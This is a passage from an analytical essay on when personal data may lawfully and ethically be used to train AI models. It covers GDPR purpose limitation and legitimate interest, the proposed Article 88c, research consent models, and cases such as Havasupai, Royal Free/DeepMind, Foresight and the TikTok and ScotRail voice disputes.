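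Diamantis thinks that a fixed standard such as consent resists this better. The difference may be small, because on Dougherty's account new customs can widen what the same words permit. But they do not widen consent that Marta has already given, whereas once a norm has shifted, she has no earlier version to point to. Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory would protect privacy better overall.

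People can disagree about the setting as much as about its norms. Nissenbaum compared web search to research in a public library, where a reader's records are confidential. Diamantis replies that Google could describe its users as an audience for advertisers, and that libraries ask for proof of identity before lending a book, a requirement few defenders of privacy would want from a search engine. The setting is even harder to identify for a general-purpose model, which may draft a love letter, summarise a medical file and write an advertisement within a minute.

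Nissenbaum has a reasonable answer for the model's use. As Diamantis notes, she denies that a social network is a new setting with its own rules, because the norms of friendship still apply between friends there. Likewise, the norms of medicine apply to a model that a clinic uses, and the norms of dating apply to one that a dating site uses. But this doesn't help at the training stage, when nobody has yet decided where the model will be used. A company training a general image generator on Marta's photograph could fill in the second column of the table but only guess at the third and fourth.

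## When may data collected for one purpose be used to train a model?

A company training a general model may not know who will use it, but in the EU it must still say why it is collecting personal data. The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with them.

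The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), expects a developer to know at least the context of the model's future use. By that standard, "developing AI" is too vague to count as a purpose. A regulator should be able to find out what type of model the developer is building, what it should be able to do, whether the developer plans to sell it, and whether it is mainly for research or commerce.

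Purpose limitation allows some secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the original one. The GDPR presumes that scientific research and statistics are compatible with the original purpose. For other new purposes, the controller must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), unless the person consents to the new use or a specific law allows it.

### Reusing customer-support chats

Suppose Marta's broadband stops working. Talking on the phone has been hard for her since her stroke, so she uses the provider's support chat. She tells the agent that the stroke is why she types slowly, gives her address and account number, and asks for another month to pay her bill. A year later the provider wants to train a general chatbot on several million such chats and sell it to other businesses.

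The first of the compatibility test's five factors is any link between the old purpose and the new one. Marta gave her details so that the provider could repair her broadband connection. Searching the chats for recurring faults would continue that work, and a bot that answers the provider's own customers is close to it. A chatbot that writes advertisements for restaurants has almost no connection to the original purpose.

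The second factor is the context in which the provider collected the data, especially its relationship with the customer. Only one company could repair Marta's connection, so she could hardly take her problem elsewhere. Customers are used to hearing that a company may record calls "for training purposes", which they take to mean training staff.

The nature of the data also matters. Most of the chats are about routers, but Marta's reveals that she is short of money and includes information about her health. The GDPR protects health data as one of its "special categories", along with data about religion, political opinions and some other subjects.

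The provider must then consider the possible consequences for its customers. Most will never notice any, but the model might memorise an address that recurs across several chats and reveal it to a stranger. This is more likely if thousands of businesses can query the model than if only a few engineers can.

Finally, safeguards count in the provider's favour. One is pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes and keeps the key separately. The provider could also test whether the finished model leaks personal data. However, identifying details are hard to remove from free text. Software that reliably finds account numbers may miss a customer's remark that she is the woman from last week's local paper.

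The GDPR assigns no weights to these factors and lets the controller consider others, so two careful lawyers could disagree about the support bot. The general chatbot should fail the compatibility test. Good safeguards reduce the harm, but they don't connect training the chatbot to the purpose the data was collected for, and the customers had no reason to expect this use. The factors overlap a good deal with contextual integrity, but the provider is the first to apply them to its own plan.

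### Data first collected on consent

The provider collected Marta's chat to perform its contract with her. It is less clear that the hospital can use the compatibility test at all if its legal basis for recording her was consent. An engineer might argue that training a speech model is close enough to the original study, but on the stricter view he has to ask her again.

The EDPB leans towards the stricter view. In its guidelines on consent, it writes that a controller that wants to use data collected with consent for another purpose needs additional consent, unless another legal basis better reflects the situation. In its guidelines on connected cars, it ruled out the compatibility test for data that a company had taken from a vehicle under the EU's ePrivacy rules, which normally require consent. The reasoning is that consent must be specific, and this requirement achieves little if the controller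 can later add related purposes on its own judgement.

The wording of Article 6(4) favours the engineer. It exempts a new use from the compatibility test if that use itself rests on consent, but it makes no exception for data first collected on consent. The GDPR's preamble adds that a compatible use needs no separate legal basis. The word "unless" in the EDPB's own guidelines also gives his argument some support.

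The Court of Justice of the European Union decided a closely related question in *Digi* (C-77/21) in October 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server fault. It failed to delete the copy, and an ethical hacker accessed it more than a year later. The Court held that copying customer data to run tests and correct errors can be compatible with the original purpose, because such errors may disrupt the service that customers are paying for. It explained that the five factors ensure a sufficiently close link between the purposes and protect customers' legitimate expectations. But keeping the copy after the tests had ended broke the separate rule on how long a controller may store data.

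*Digi* helps a provider that analyses its chats for faults much more than one that sells a chatbot. It does not settle the dispute about consent, because Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts.

The two views will often lead to the same result. A form that asks Marta to agree to one study gives her reason to expect that the hospital will ask again before doing something else, and her expectations are part of the context. The views differ over small changes for which asking for new consent seems excessive, such as replaying her recordings to check whether a microphone was faulty. On either view, compatibility lets the hospital do something she has not agreed to because it is close to something she did agree to, without widening the scope of her consent.

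### Legitimate interest

Many developers have never dealt with the people whose data they use. They collect it by web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Private organisations often rely on legitimate interest when they scrape for training, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft released for consultation in July.

A scraper collects the pages for training from the start, so on the usual reading its purpose never changes and it can skip the compatibility test. Marta's broadband provider has to pass that test, so in this respect the law is stricter for a company she deals with than for a stranger. Lawyers dispute whether a compatible use also needs its own legal basis, so a careful provider would establish a legitimate interest as well.

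Both EDPB documents set the same three conditions for legitimate interest, and a developer must meet all of them. The first is that the interest is lawful, precisely stated and real, not speculative. The EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example of such an interest, so few chatbot makers will fail this condition.

The second condition is necessity. The processing must serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to serve it just as effectively, such as training a model without personal data. The draft guidelines suggest considering synthetic data, setting precise criteria for what to collect, and leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping. Makers of general models can usually argue that these alternatives are less effective because more text gives a better model. The broadband provider has a weaker argument if it only wants a support bot, because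 a bot could learn how to restart a router from manuals and invented conversations.

The third condition is that the interests, rights and freedoms of the people in the data do not override the developer's interest. The developer has to consider how revealing the data are, how many people they cover, whether any are children, and how others might use the model, including for fraud and deepfakes. Benefits to the people in the data count in the developer's favour.

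Much then depends on what people could reasonably expect when their data were collected. The EDPB warns that neither mentioning AI in a privacy policy nor meeting all the GDPR's transparency rules is enough by itself to establish this. It wants regulators to consider whether the data were public, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether people knew that their data were online. It also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could override users' interests, because the processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it.

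A developer whose interest would otherwise be overridden can add safeguards that go beyond what the GDPR already requires. It could replace real names with invented ones, or leave a gap between collection and training to give people time to act. It could also offer an unconditional opt-out before training starts. This would give Marta more than the ordinary right to object under Article 21. To use that right, she needs grounds relating to her particular situation, and the developer may still continue if it can show compelling reasons that override hers.

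The developer does all this weighing itself and does not have to publish the result, so how strict the test is depends on how regulators and courts review that weighing.

### Public posts and private messages

In May 2025, Meta planned to start training its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to begin.

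After a provisional examination, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. In weighing the interests, it relied heavily on the posts already being public and findable through search engines. Meta had also told users about the plan, and they could object or make their posts private. The Irish regulator, which leads supervision of Meta in the EU, had not tried to stop the plan.

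Public posts also contain sensitive data, often about people other than the author. The court held that this did not prevent the training. It drew on *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search engines. In that case, the Court of Justice applied the ban on processing sensitive data only within the limits of an operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so in practice a search engine has to act when somebody asks it to remove a link.

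Privacy campaigners and some lawyers criticised the ruling, and its treatment of sensitive data is its weakest part. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice had held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban applies even if only one item is sensitive. The comparison with search engines is also strained, because removing a post from a trained model is harder than deleting a link. Someone who wrote a public post in 2010 could not have expected this use, and a person who appears in a friend's photograph cannot change the friend's settings.

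The ruling came from one regional court in urgent proceedings, so it binds few others. But the EDPB has since moved somewhat closer to the court's position, accepting in draft guidelines that *GC and Others* can be relevant to sensitive data that a scraper picks up incidentally, if the developer takes measures against collecting and spreading such data. Developers would have to analyse each case separately.

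On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that several technology companies had planned to train models on data that their AI agents extract from users' email and direct messages. The companies committed not to do so after what the Commission calls extensive engagement. The Commission regards such training as a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. It is concerned partly because a person who writes to a friend is unlikely to know that the friend has connected an agent to the account.

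The statement is not a formal decision. It names no company and leaves out the legal reasoning, and no court has tested it. It also does not settle the case of the support chats, because the broadband provider was a party to those conversations and did not have to read messages between other people. Still, Marta wrote to one agent about one fault, which is closer to a private message than to a public post.

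### A new article for AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed settling the legal basis through legislation. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would add an Article 88c to the GDPR expressly allowing AI companies to rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB and the EDPS (2026), which supervises the EU institutions' own data processing, replied that the article was unnecessary because legitimate interest was already available in some cases.

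The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first rejected Article 88c too. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that a compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed it. By September it was back as Article 88bis in a leaked draft from Ireland, which held the Council's presidency. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's education unions, protested that the draft had dropped the Commission's safeguards, including an exclusion for children and a right to object. Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that a later draft restored a right to object after several countries had argued for it. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right, but the Council's text refers to the ordinary one in Article 21.

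The position the Council adopted on 21 October 2026 (ST 14756/26) includes a rule on incidental sensitive data. According to KIberblick's summary, a developer may not set out to collect sensitive data, but it may be present in the training data incidentally. A developer who finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Marta's remark about her stroke could well count as incidental among millions of messages about routers, but her hospital recordings could not, because a study of stroke patients collects health data on purpose.

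Under another new article, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. If the broadband provider replaced every identifier in its chats and sold the chats to a developer who could not trace the customers, the developer might be able to train on them without being subject to the GDPR, though the provider would still be bound by it.

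The privacy organisation noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the Council's position "digital expropriation". It argues that the text automatically treats AI companies' interests as overriding, even for people who were never their customers and for data entered decades ago. It regards the Council's references to existing rights and duties as empty, since these would apply anyway. It expects large American companies, which already hold the most data, to benefit most.

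On the first point, noyb seems to overstate its case. KIberblick reads the article as leaving the weighing of interests in place, because the article refers to the existing legal basis, which includes that weighing. ETUCE, which represents education unions, raises a subtler objection. It argues that singling out AI development as a legitimate interest in law would create a presumption that such processing has great value to society, which would bias the weighing in its favour from the start. On the right to object, noyb is correct about training based on legitimate interest, where Article 21 already applies. According to KIberblick, the Council would extend that right to AI processing on any legal basis, which would be new.

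Supporters' main argument is competitiveness. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister whom White quotes, expects the package as a whole to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Aura Salla, one of the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the file, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Stroebele Romero reports that, to address the worry about American companies, Salla would bring European data into trade talks so that those companies at least have to pay for it, though she would prefer the data to stay in Europe. Article 88bis contains no such condition. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Council wants the Commission to study whether the burden on small and medium-sized firms is proportionate.

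The two sides disagree partly because they describe the article differently. If it only confirms what developers may already do, no one loses much, but it can do little for competitiveness beyond reducing legal uncertainty. If it also allows training that would fail the test today, European firms gain more, and so does everyone else who holds old data. Courts would have to decide which description is right, but the unions' point about a presumption suggests that the article would do more than clarify the law.

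Some people who would apply the new rule are sceptical of it. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 compliance professionals in Irish financial services. Of these, 64% opposed the proposal and 20% supported it as a way to cut red tape. The sample is small and was not drawn from AI developers.

Parliament is divided too. Salla's counterpart, Marina Kaljurand, rejects any compromise on data protection, and the two have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Negotiations with the Council can't start until Parliament has a position, which is due in February 2027. For now, the existing test applies.

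### The United States and India

The United States has no general equivalent of purpose limitation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, which in privacy cases has mostly meant holding companies to their promises. If Marta's provider were American and had promised to use her chats only for support, training a chatbot on them would break that promise. In 2024 the FTC warned that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training on data already collected could also be unfair or deceptive. But if the policy had mentioned AI development from the start, the FTC would have a much weaker case. Some laws go further, such as California's, which requires a new use to be compatible with the context in which the company collected the data.

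India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent except for a closed list of uses, such as medical emergencies, disaster relief, state benefits and certain employment purposes. The list also covers data that a person volunteers for a stated purpose, but only for that purpose. It has no general exception for legitimate interests, so an Indian provider would normally need Marta's consent to train a general chatbot on her chats. However, the Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so a developer who scraped her public posts would not need her consent or a listed exception.

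## What does research ethics allow with data from earlier studies?

The GDPR exempts scientific research from the compatibility test that Marta's broadband provider would have to pass, provided that researchers apply safeguards. Many of these safeguards come from medicine, where researchers debated reuse long before anyone trained AI models on web data. A blood sample can be frozen for decades, and a new laboratory technique can extract information from it that nobody imagined when the donor signed the consent form. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent a condition of experimenting on people. It was written for experiments on the body and gives less guidance on what a second researcher may do with blood left over from an earlier study.

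### Blood given for diabetes research

The Havasupai are a small tribe in the Grand Canyon with a very high rate of diabetes. From 1990 to 1994, members gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University, hoping to find out why. In 2003 they discovered that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding, as Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities* recounts. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, all three topics are highly taboo in Havasupai culture. The migration research also contradicted the tribe's traditional account of its origins.

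The consent form mentioned studying the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders", and the geneticist responsible maintained that she had permission for wider genetic studies. The donors believed they were helping with diabetes research. Studying schizophrenia fits the form's wording, but studying migration doesn't on any natural reading. On Millum and Bromwich's account of consent, it is doubtful that the donors agreed even to the schizophrenia study, because diabetes research may have been the only use that both they and the researchers had in mind.

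The tribe sued in 2004. A trial court dismissed the case, an appeals court reinstated it, and the parties settled in April 2010. Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) reports that the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members. The board also returned the samples and promised help with a clinic and a school. University officials denied wrongdoing, according to Inside Higher Ed. Because the case settled, no court ruled on what the consent covered.

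The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses the case in its bioethics teaching. NIH's *Arizona State University Case* concludes that broad consent has limits and that some groups of donors may need to exclude particular research topics. Removing the donors' names would not have helped much, because a finding about inbreeding among the Havasupai concerns every Havasupai, including those who never gave blood.

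### Asking once, asking again, or not asking

Marta's form was study-specific, so a colleague who wants her recordings for a different project has to ask her again. With tiered consent, the hospital would have given her a list of possible uses at the start, and she might have ticked "other stroke research" and left "commercial companies" blank. Broad consent would have covered a whole area of research, usually with a committee to decide which projects belong in it. With dynamic consent, the hospital would stay in touch with her, for example through a website, where it would describe each new project and she could change her earlier answers. Under a waiver, an ethics committee allows the research to go ahead without her consent.

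A menu can only list uses that somebody has thought of. Dynamic consent handles new uses better, but it depends on people answering messages. Much of the practical difference between dynamic and broad consent is in what happens when someone doesn't reply. If Marta ignores an email about a new project, her recordings stay out of it under dynamic consent but are included under broad consent.

Amy McGuire and colleagues (2011) tested how much the consent form affects people's decisions about sharing their data. They randomly gave 323 people joining genome studies in Houston one of three forms. One included public release of the person's genetic data, one let them accept or refuse it, and one added the option of a restricted database. At first, 83.9% ended up with public release. After the researchers explained all three forms and let everyone choose again, 53.1% chose public release, 33.1% chose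 the restricted database and 13.7% wanted no sharing. Much of the original agreement therefore seems to have come from the form. Offering a real choice lost the studies almost no participants, as only one person declined to join a genome study because of data sharing.

The evidence on dynamic consent is weaker than that trial's evidence on tiered consent. The CHRIS study in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011 and enrolled 13,393 people in its first round. Few of them changed their choices, though participants said they valued being able to. Those who didn't may have been content with their choices or may have stopped paying attention. Because everyone in CHRIS had dynamic consent, the study cannot show whether it improved understanding or prevented people from dropping out.

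An online experiment by Laura Beskow and colleagues (2017) offers some indirect evidence on understanding. The least educated readers understood a simplified biobank consent form no better than a traditional one. But sending people back to the passages they had misunderstood and questioning them again improved understanding at every level of education. A dynamic consent website could include this step, but one that only sends notices and collects clicks would lack it.

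### The American exemption for anonymous data

In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. A revision that took effect in 2018 added broad consent as an option for storing and reusing identifiable data and samples. In the consent form, researchers must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover the later studies. They must also describe the data, whether they might share them, and the types of institution that might use them. Researchers may store and use the data indefinitely if they state this in the form. If participants won't hear about individual studies, the form must include this fact and a statement that they might have refused some of those studies.

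If a hospital asks Marta for broad consent and she refuses, an ethics committee cannot later waive consent for storing or reusing her identifiable recordings. If she has not refused, a committee may waive consent when the research carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without identifiable data, and would not harm participants' rights and welfare. Researchers must also inform participants afterwards where appropriate.

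These rules apply only to identifiable data. If researchers cannot readily work out who the people are, the work is not human subjects research under the Common Rule, and they need neither consent nor a waiver. Even if Marta had refused broad consent, the hospital could remove the identifiers from her file and use the rest. New consent forms must state whether this might happen. But hospitals have little reason to ask for broad consent, because they would then have to keep track of everyone who refuses, and they can avoid the whole procedure by removing identifiers.

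The exemption is poorly suited to AI. Removing Marta's name from a recording leaves her voice in it, and a model trained on the recording may be able to reproduce that voice. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, so they could address this problem. Until they do, much depends on whether a researcher could "readily" identify a speaker, and that gets easier as speaker recognition improves.

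### What counts as research in Europe

European researchers cannot avoid the GDPR just by replacing names with codes, because a hospital that holds the key to those codes still holds personal data. They rely on the GDPR's special rules for research, which the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) explain. The consultation closed on 25 June 2026, and the Board had not adopted a final version by early December.

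The draft gives six marks of genuine research:

- it follows the systematic methods of its field;
- it keeps to the field's ethical standards;
- it aims at verifiable results, which the researchers open to criticism and share;
- qualified researchers carry it out, free to choose their questions and publish their answers;
- it aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, though it may also make money;
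- it could contribute something new to science or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

The Board presumes that a project with all six is research. An organisation whose project lacks some of them has to justify calling it research. In one of the Board's examples, a start-up's project counts as research because it studies bias in generative AI together with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. A shop that analyses its customers' purchases to improve its marketing does not qualify. A company that trained a speech model on Marta's recordings and published nothing about it would look more like the shop, even if its engineering were advanced.

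A project that qualifies doesn't need the compatibility test, even if a different organisation collected the data for something unrelated to research. The presumption doesn't apply in the other direction, so a hospital that collected recordings for research has to go through the test before using them for a commercial product.

The presumption doesn't supply a legal basis either. The EDPB thinks researchers can often rely on the legal basis for the original use, but if that was consent, it again expects them to get new consent or have another suitable basis. Marta's recordings also reveal information about her health, so the hospital must satisfy the extra rules for sensitive data, for instance by getting her explicit consent or relying on a national law on research.

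Her signature on the form may not have been consent under the GDPR. Research ethics requires her agreement to take part in the study, and the Board treats this as separate from her consent to the processing of her data. A hospital may ask for both on one form if it keeps the two requests distinct. If it asked only whether she would take part, and relied on another legal basis for processing her data, she has no data protection consent to extend or withdraw.

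### Conditions on broad consent

The Board accepts broad consent, but considers "scientific research" too vague a purpose. It would accept "medical research in the field of oncology", or a description by intended result, such as finding better treatments through genetics. Before each project begins, the researchers must check that it falls within the area participants agreed to and that participants could reasonably expect it. Otherwise, they must ask participants for new consent. If Marta had agreed to research on speech disorders after stroke, her consent would probably cover a model that transcribes slurred speech, even if nobody had planned it when she agreed, but not a model that narrates audiobooks in her voice.

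Because participants know less at the start, the Board wants them to have more control later. Researchers should publish details of each project as it develops and offer updates, such as a newsletter, so that participants can withdraw if they dislike what they read. They should also consider an independent oversight body, a trustee who controls access to the data, and an expiry date. One of the Board's examples, a network of university hospitals, has all of these except the trustee. The hospitals ask patients to share their treatment data for research in listed medical disciplines, and an ethics committee reviews each project. After five years the hospitals stop adding new data unless the patient agrees again, and they ask patients separately before adding a discipline to the list. This mixture of broad and dynamic consent seems sensible because patients need to attend only to changes that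 matter.

If Marta withdraws and asks the hospital to erase her data, the hospital can refuse on research grounds only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The Board reads this exception narrowly. A study of a rare disease with a handful of patients might qualify, because each patient matters to the result. Refusal is harder to justify in a study with very many participants. By that reasoning, a developer with data from several thousand speakers could rarely claim that it needs Marta's files in particular.

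The six marks may change, because the Digital Omnibus would put a definition of scientific research into the GDPR. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, expects that definition to influence other EU laws, including a copyright exception for research that the Commission is considering. Privacy Next, in its response to the consultation, objects that the Board is building its own detailed definition while legislators are still debating theirs. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* asks legislators to define research by its methods and not by its expected contribution to innovation. That would protect basic research and make it harder for a company to classify product development as research merely because the product is new.

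Britain has adopted a looser standard. According to the ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not. It also lets people consent to broader areas of related research if researchers follow the relevant ethical standards.

### Royal Free and DeepMind

Two British cases tested what hospitals and health authorities may do with patient records without asking the patients. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to give DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used the records to test the safety of Streams, an app it was building to warn doctors when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury. Streams applied a fixed formula from the National Health Service (NHS) and did not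 learn from the records, although people often remember this as a case about AI training.

The Royal Free argued that the transfer was direct care, for which a patient's consent is implied, as when a doctor sends blood to a laboratory without asking the patient to sign a form. Kidney injury can also strike patients who came to hospital for something else, which gave the trust a reason to include everyone. Critics replied that most of the 1.6 million patients would never need an alert, and that DeepMind was not treating them. Fiona Caldicott, who advised on the confidentiality of patients' records as National Data Guardian, concluded that the purpose of the transfer was to test the app, so implied consent did not cover it. Patients expect hospital staff to share information in order to treat them, but testing software that may one day help other patients is a different purpose, even if the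 same doctors arrange it.

In July 2017 the ICO found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, partly because patients would not have expected this use of their records. It imposed no fine but required changes and an audit, and it closed the matter in 2019. Andrew Prismall, a former patient, later sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of the whole group of patients. The High Court struck out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. The claim failed because suing as one group required every member to have a viable case on the facts they all shared, and the information about some patients was too slight to support one. The courts did not find that the transfer had been proper. Google has since retired Streams.

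### Foresight

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight on the records of about 57 million people in England, after names and other direct identifiers were removed. Foresight learns to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the researchers built it on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and that Meta had no access to the records. The training took place inside a secure data environment run by NHS England, which leads the health service there.

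The records included data from general practitioners (GPs) that NHS England had collected for COVID-19 research. In May 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful. The committee said it had not known that anyone was using the pandemic data to train an AI model (Digital Health, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). In a statement published by the RCGP (2025), the College's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said she wanted to be sure that nobody was using data "beyond its scope". The committee asked for a pause and for NHS England to refer itself to the ICO.

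GPs had a legal interest as well as a professional one, because each practice is the controller of its patients' records and is accountable for how it shares them (Ali 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). The dispute was about the scope of a permission between institutions, since none of the 57 million patients had given a consent whose scope could be disputed. It still resembled the dispute over Marta's form, because NHS England had obtained the data under one description and the researchers were now using them under another.

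The project's defenders said the description still fitted. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the aim as helping clinicians and planners predict health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic" while protecting patients' privacy. The researchers hoped to find people who would benefit from early treatment. The link to the pandemic is real but weak, because a model that predicts the next event in anyone's medical history can help with almost any other condition as much as with the after-effects of COVID-19. In King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), Richard Dobson, one of the lead researchers, calls the data "broad but shallow" and hopes to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans. Adding these makes sense for a general medical model but goes well beyond research on one disease.

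The defenders had a stronger argument about security, since the records stayed in the secure environment. Still, a long medical history can identify someone without a name. A person who knows when a neighbour gave birth, broke a leg and had a cancer operation may be able to find the neighbour's record from those dates alone. medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, says that even the model's developers and the ICO accept that the data remain personal.

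NHS England paused Foresight in June 2025, and its page still described the project as paused in July 2026. The researchers have released a preprint since the pause, but medConfidential complains in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that it contains no results from the secure environment, because the team had not asked for any to be checked and released before the pause. The group also says that nobody has submitted the project for approval since the pause. It therefore asks what the original publicity about the model's promise was based on, which is a fair question regardless of the legal dispute.

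medConfidential does not want to ban AI from patient records. It would let researchers build and test models inside the secure environment and take out only findings that other people can check, such as which patients benefit from a drug. The model itself would stay inside, since it might contain patient data in a form that nobody can inspect.

### Permission to train without permission to release

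NIH already has a rule of this kind for the human genomic data in its controlled-access repositories. To use the data, researchers must apply, describe their project and sign an agreement not to share the data with anyone outside the application. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, an NIH notice issued in March 2025, extended that agreement to models. It classes a generative model trained on the data, including its parameters, as a "data derivative", so the restrictions on the data also apply to the model.

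An approved researcher may still train a generative model if NIH approves that use. She may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and she must give it up when the project closes, though she can apply for a renewal. Pasting the data into a public chatbot also breaks the agreement. If Marta's hospital adopted the same rule, the engineers could train a speech model on her recordings for an approved study, but they could not post the model online or keep it for the next product.

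NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) explains that the agency banned sharing because generative models may memorise and leak their training data. NIH called the ban a temporary pause and asked for advice on techniques to reduce the risk. It later proposed a wider revision of its rules on controlled-access data.

The pause hinders research, because other researchers cannot test a model they are not allowed to have, and a team that must destroy its model at the end of a project may have to pay to train it again. If better techniques could show that a model reveals nothing about any donor, NIH would lose its stated reason for holding the model back. That would not resolve the Havasupai's complaint, because they objected to what researchers had set out to learn from their blood. Researchers could still use a model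 that reveals nothing about individual donors to study a question the donors never agreed to.

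## Does permission to train cover what the model generates?

Permission to train a model has to cover some of what the model generates, because training it would be pointless if nobody could ever run it. If Marta lets the hospital train a model to transcribe slurred speech, she has agreed that it may produce transcripts. Disputes begin when a model produces something about a particular person, such as memorised data, a new inference about them, or a digital replica (a computer-made likeness or voice that others would take for theirs).

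### Copies, inferences and replicas

Suppose Marta agreed to the training, and the model later gives a user the address she mentioned at the start of a session. Only the recipient is new, but she told the hospital her address in confidence, and her consent to training did not waive her claim to confidentiality. If the hospital warned her that leaks were possible, she accepted a risk, but the hospital still has a duty to prevent them, just as a patient who accepts the risk of infection from surgery can still complain about dirty instruments.

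Consent to training hardly matters when a model makes inferences about people, because it can assess people whose data never trained it, as Target did with its customers. If engineers train a model to estimate from a voice whether the speaker has had a stroke, an insurer could run it on Marta's voicemail. The insurer would need a justification for that use, whatever she agreed to earlier. In the EU it would need a strong one, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that information can count as sensitive data even if the sensitive fact can only be deduced from it.

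A replica can wrong Marta even if it contains nothing she said and reveals no fact about her, because people attribute to her words she did not choose. Consent to training covers a replica only if the training was meant to produce one. For example, a patient who is losing her speech may record her voice so that a device can later speak for her. Even then, she has agreed only to the device saying what she wants to say, not to its voice appearing in an advertisement.

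### Two voices sold on

In 2018 Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor, recorded thousands of English sentences for the Institute of Acoustics in China. She said the job was for translations. About two years later she recognised her voice in TikTok's text-to-speech feature, where users could make it say anything they typed, including obscenities. She sued TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, in May 2021. TikTok soon switched to another voice, and the parties settled that September on undisclosed terms, so no court decided what the job had permitted.

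Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice-over artist, recorded for the Swedish company ReadSpeaker in 2021. In May 2025 ScotRail, Scotland's state-owned train operator, introduced an AI announcer named Iona that ReadSpeaker had trained on her voice. Claridge (2025) reports in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer* that Potter believed her recordings would train accessibility and e-learning software, and did not know that her contract allowed the company to sell her voice for AI purposes years later. Such software often reads text aloud, so the dispute may be mainly about where a model could speak in her voice, rather than whether it could.

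STV News' *Actress says ScotRail's new AI announcer uses her voice data without permission* reports that Gayanne Potter offered to repay her "minimal" fee if ReadSpeaker deleted her data, but the company refused. It replied that it had a contract to use her voice. ScotRail told her the matter was between her and ReadSpeaker, according to The Independent. Equity, the British performers' union, argued in Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* that using a voice clone without informed and explicit consent would infringe its members' data protection rights.

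Equity and ReadSpeaker were relying on different kinds of permission. If ReadSpeaker's right to process Potter's voice data depends on consent under data protection law, she can withdraw that consent, but if it depends on the contract, she cannot end it alone. Millum and Bromwich's account of consent also raises the question of whether she and the company ever had the same uses in mind, though a signed contract is strong evidence in the company's favour.

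Publicity got the voice replaced after negotiation had failed. BBC News' *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains* reports that in August 2025 the government agency Transport Scotland said ScotRail would introduce another voice "as soon as practicable". The replacement, launched that December, is also synthetic and made with ReadSpeaker, but it uses the voice of a ScotRail employee, Vannessa Sloan. Rail Technology Magazine quotes a ScotRail director calling it "ethically produced".

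### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

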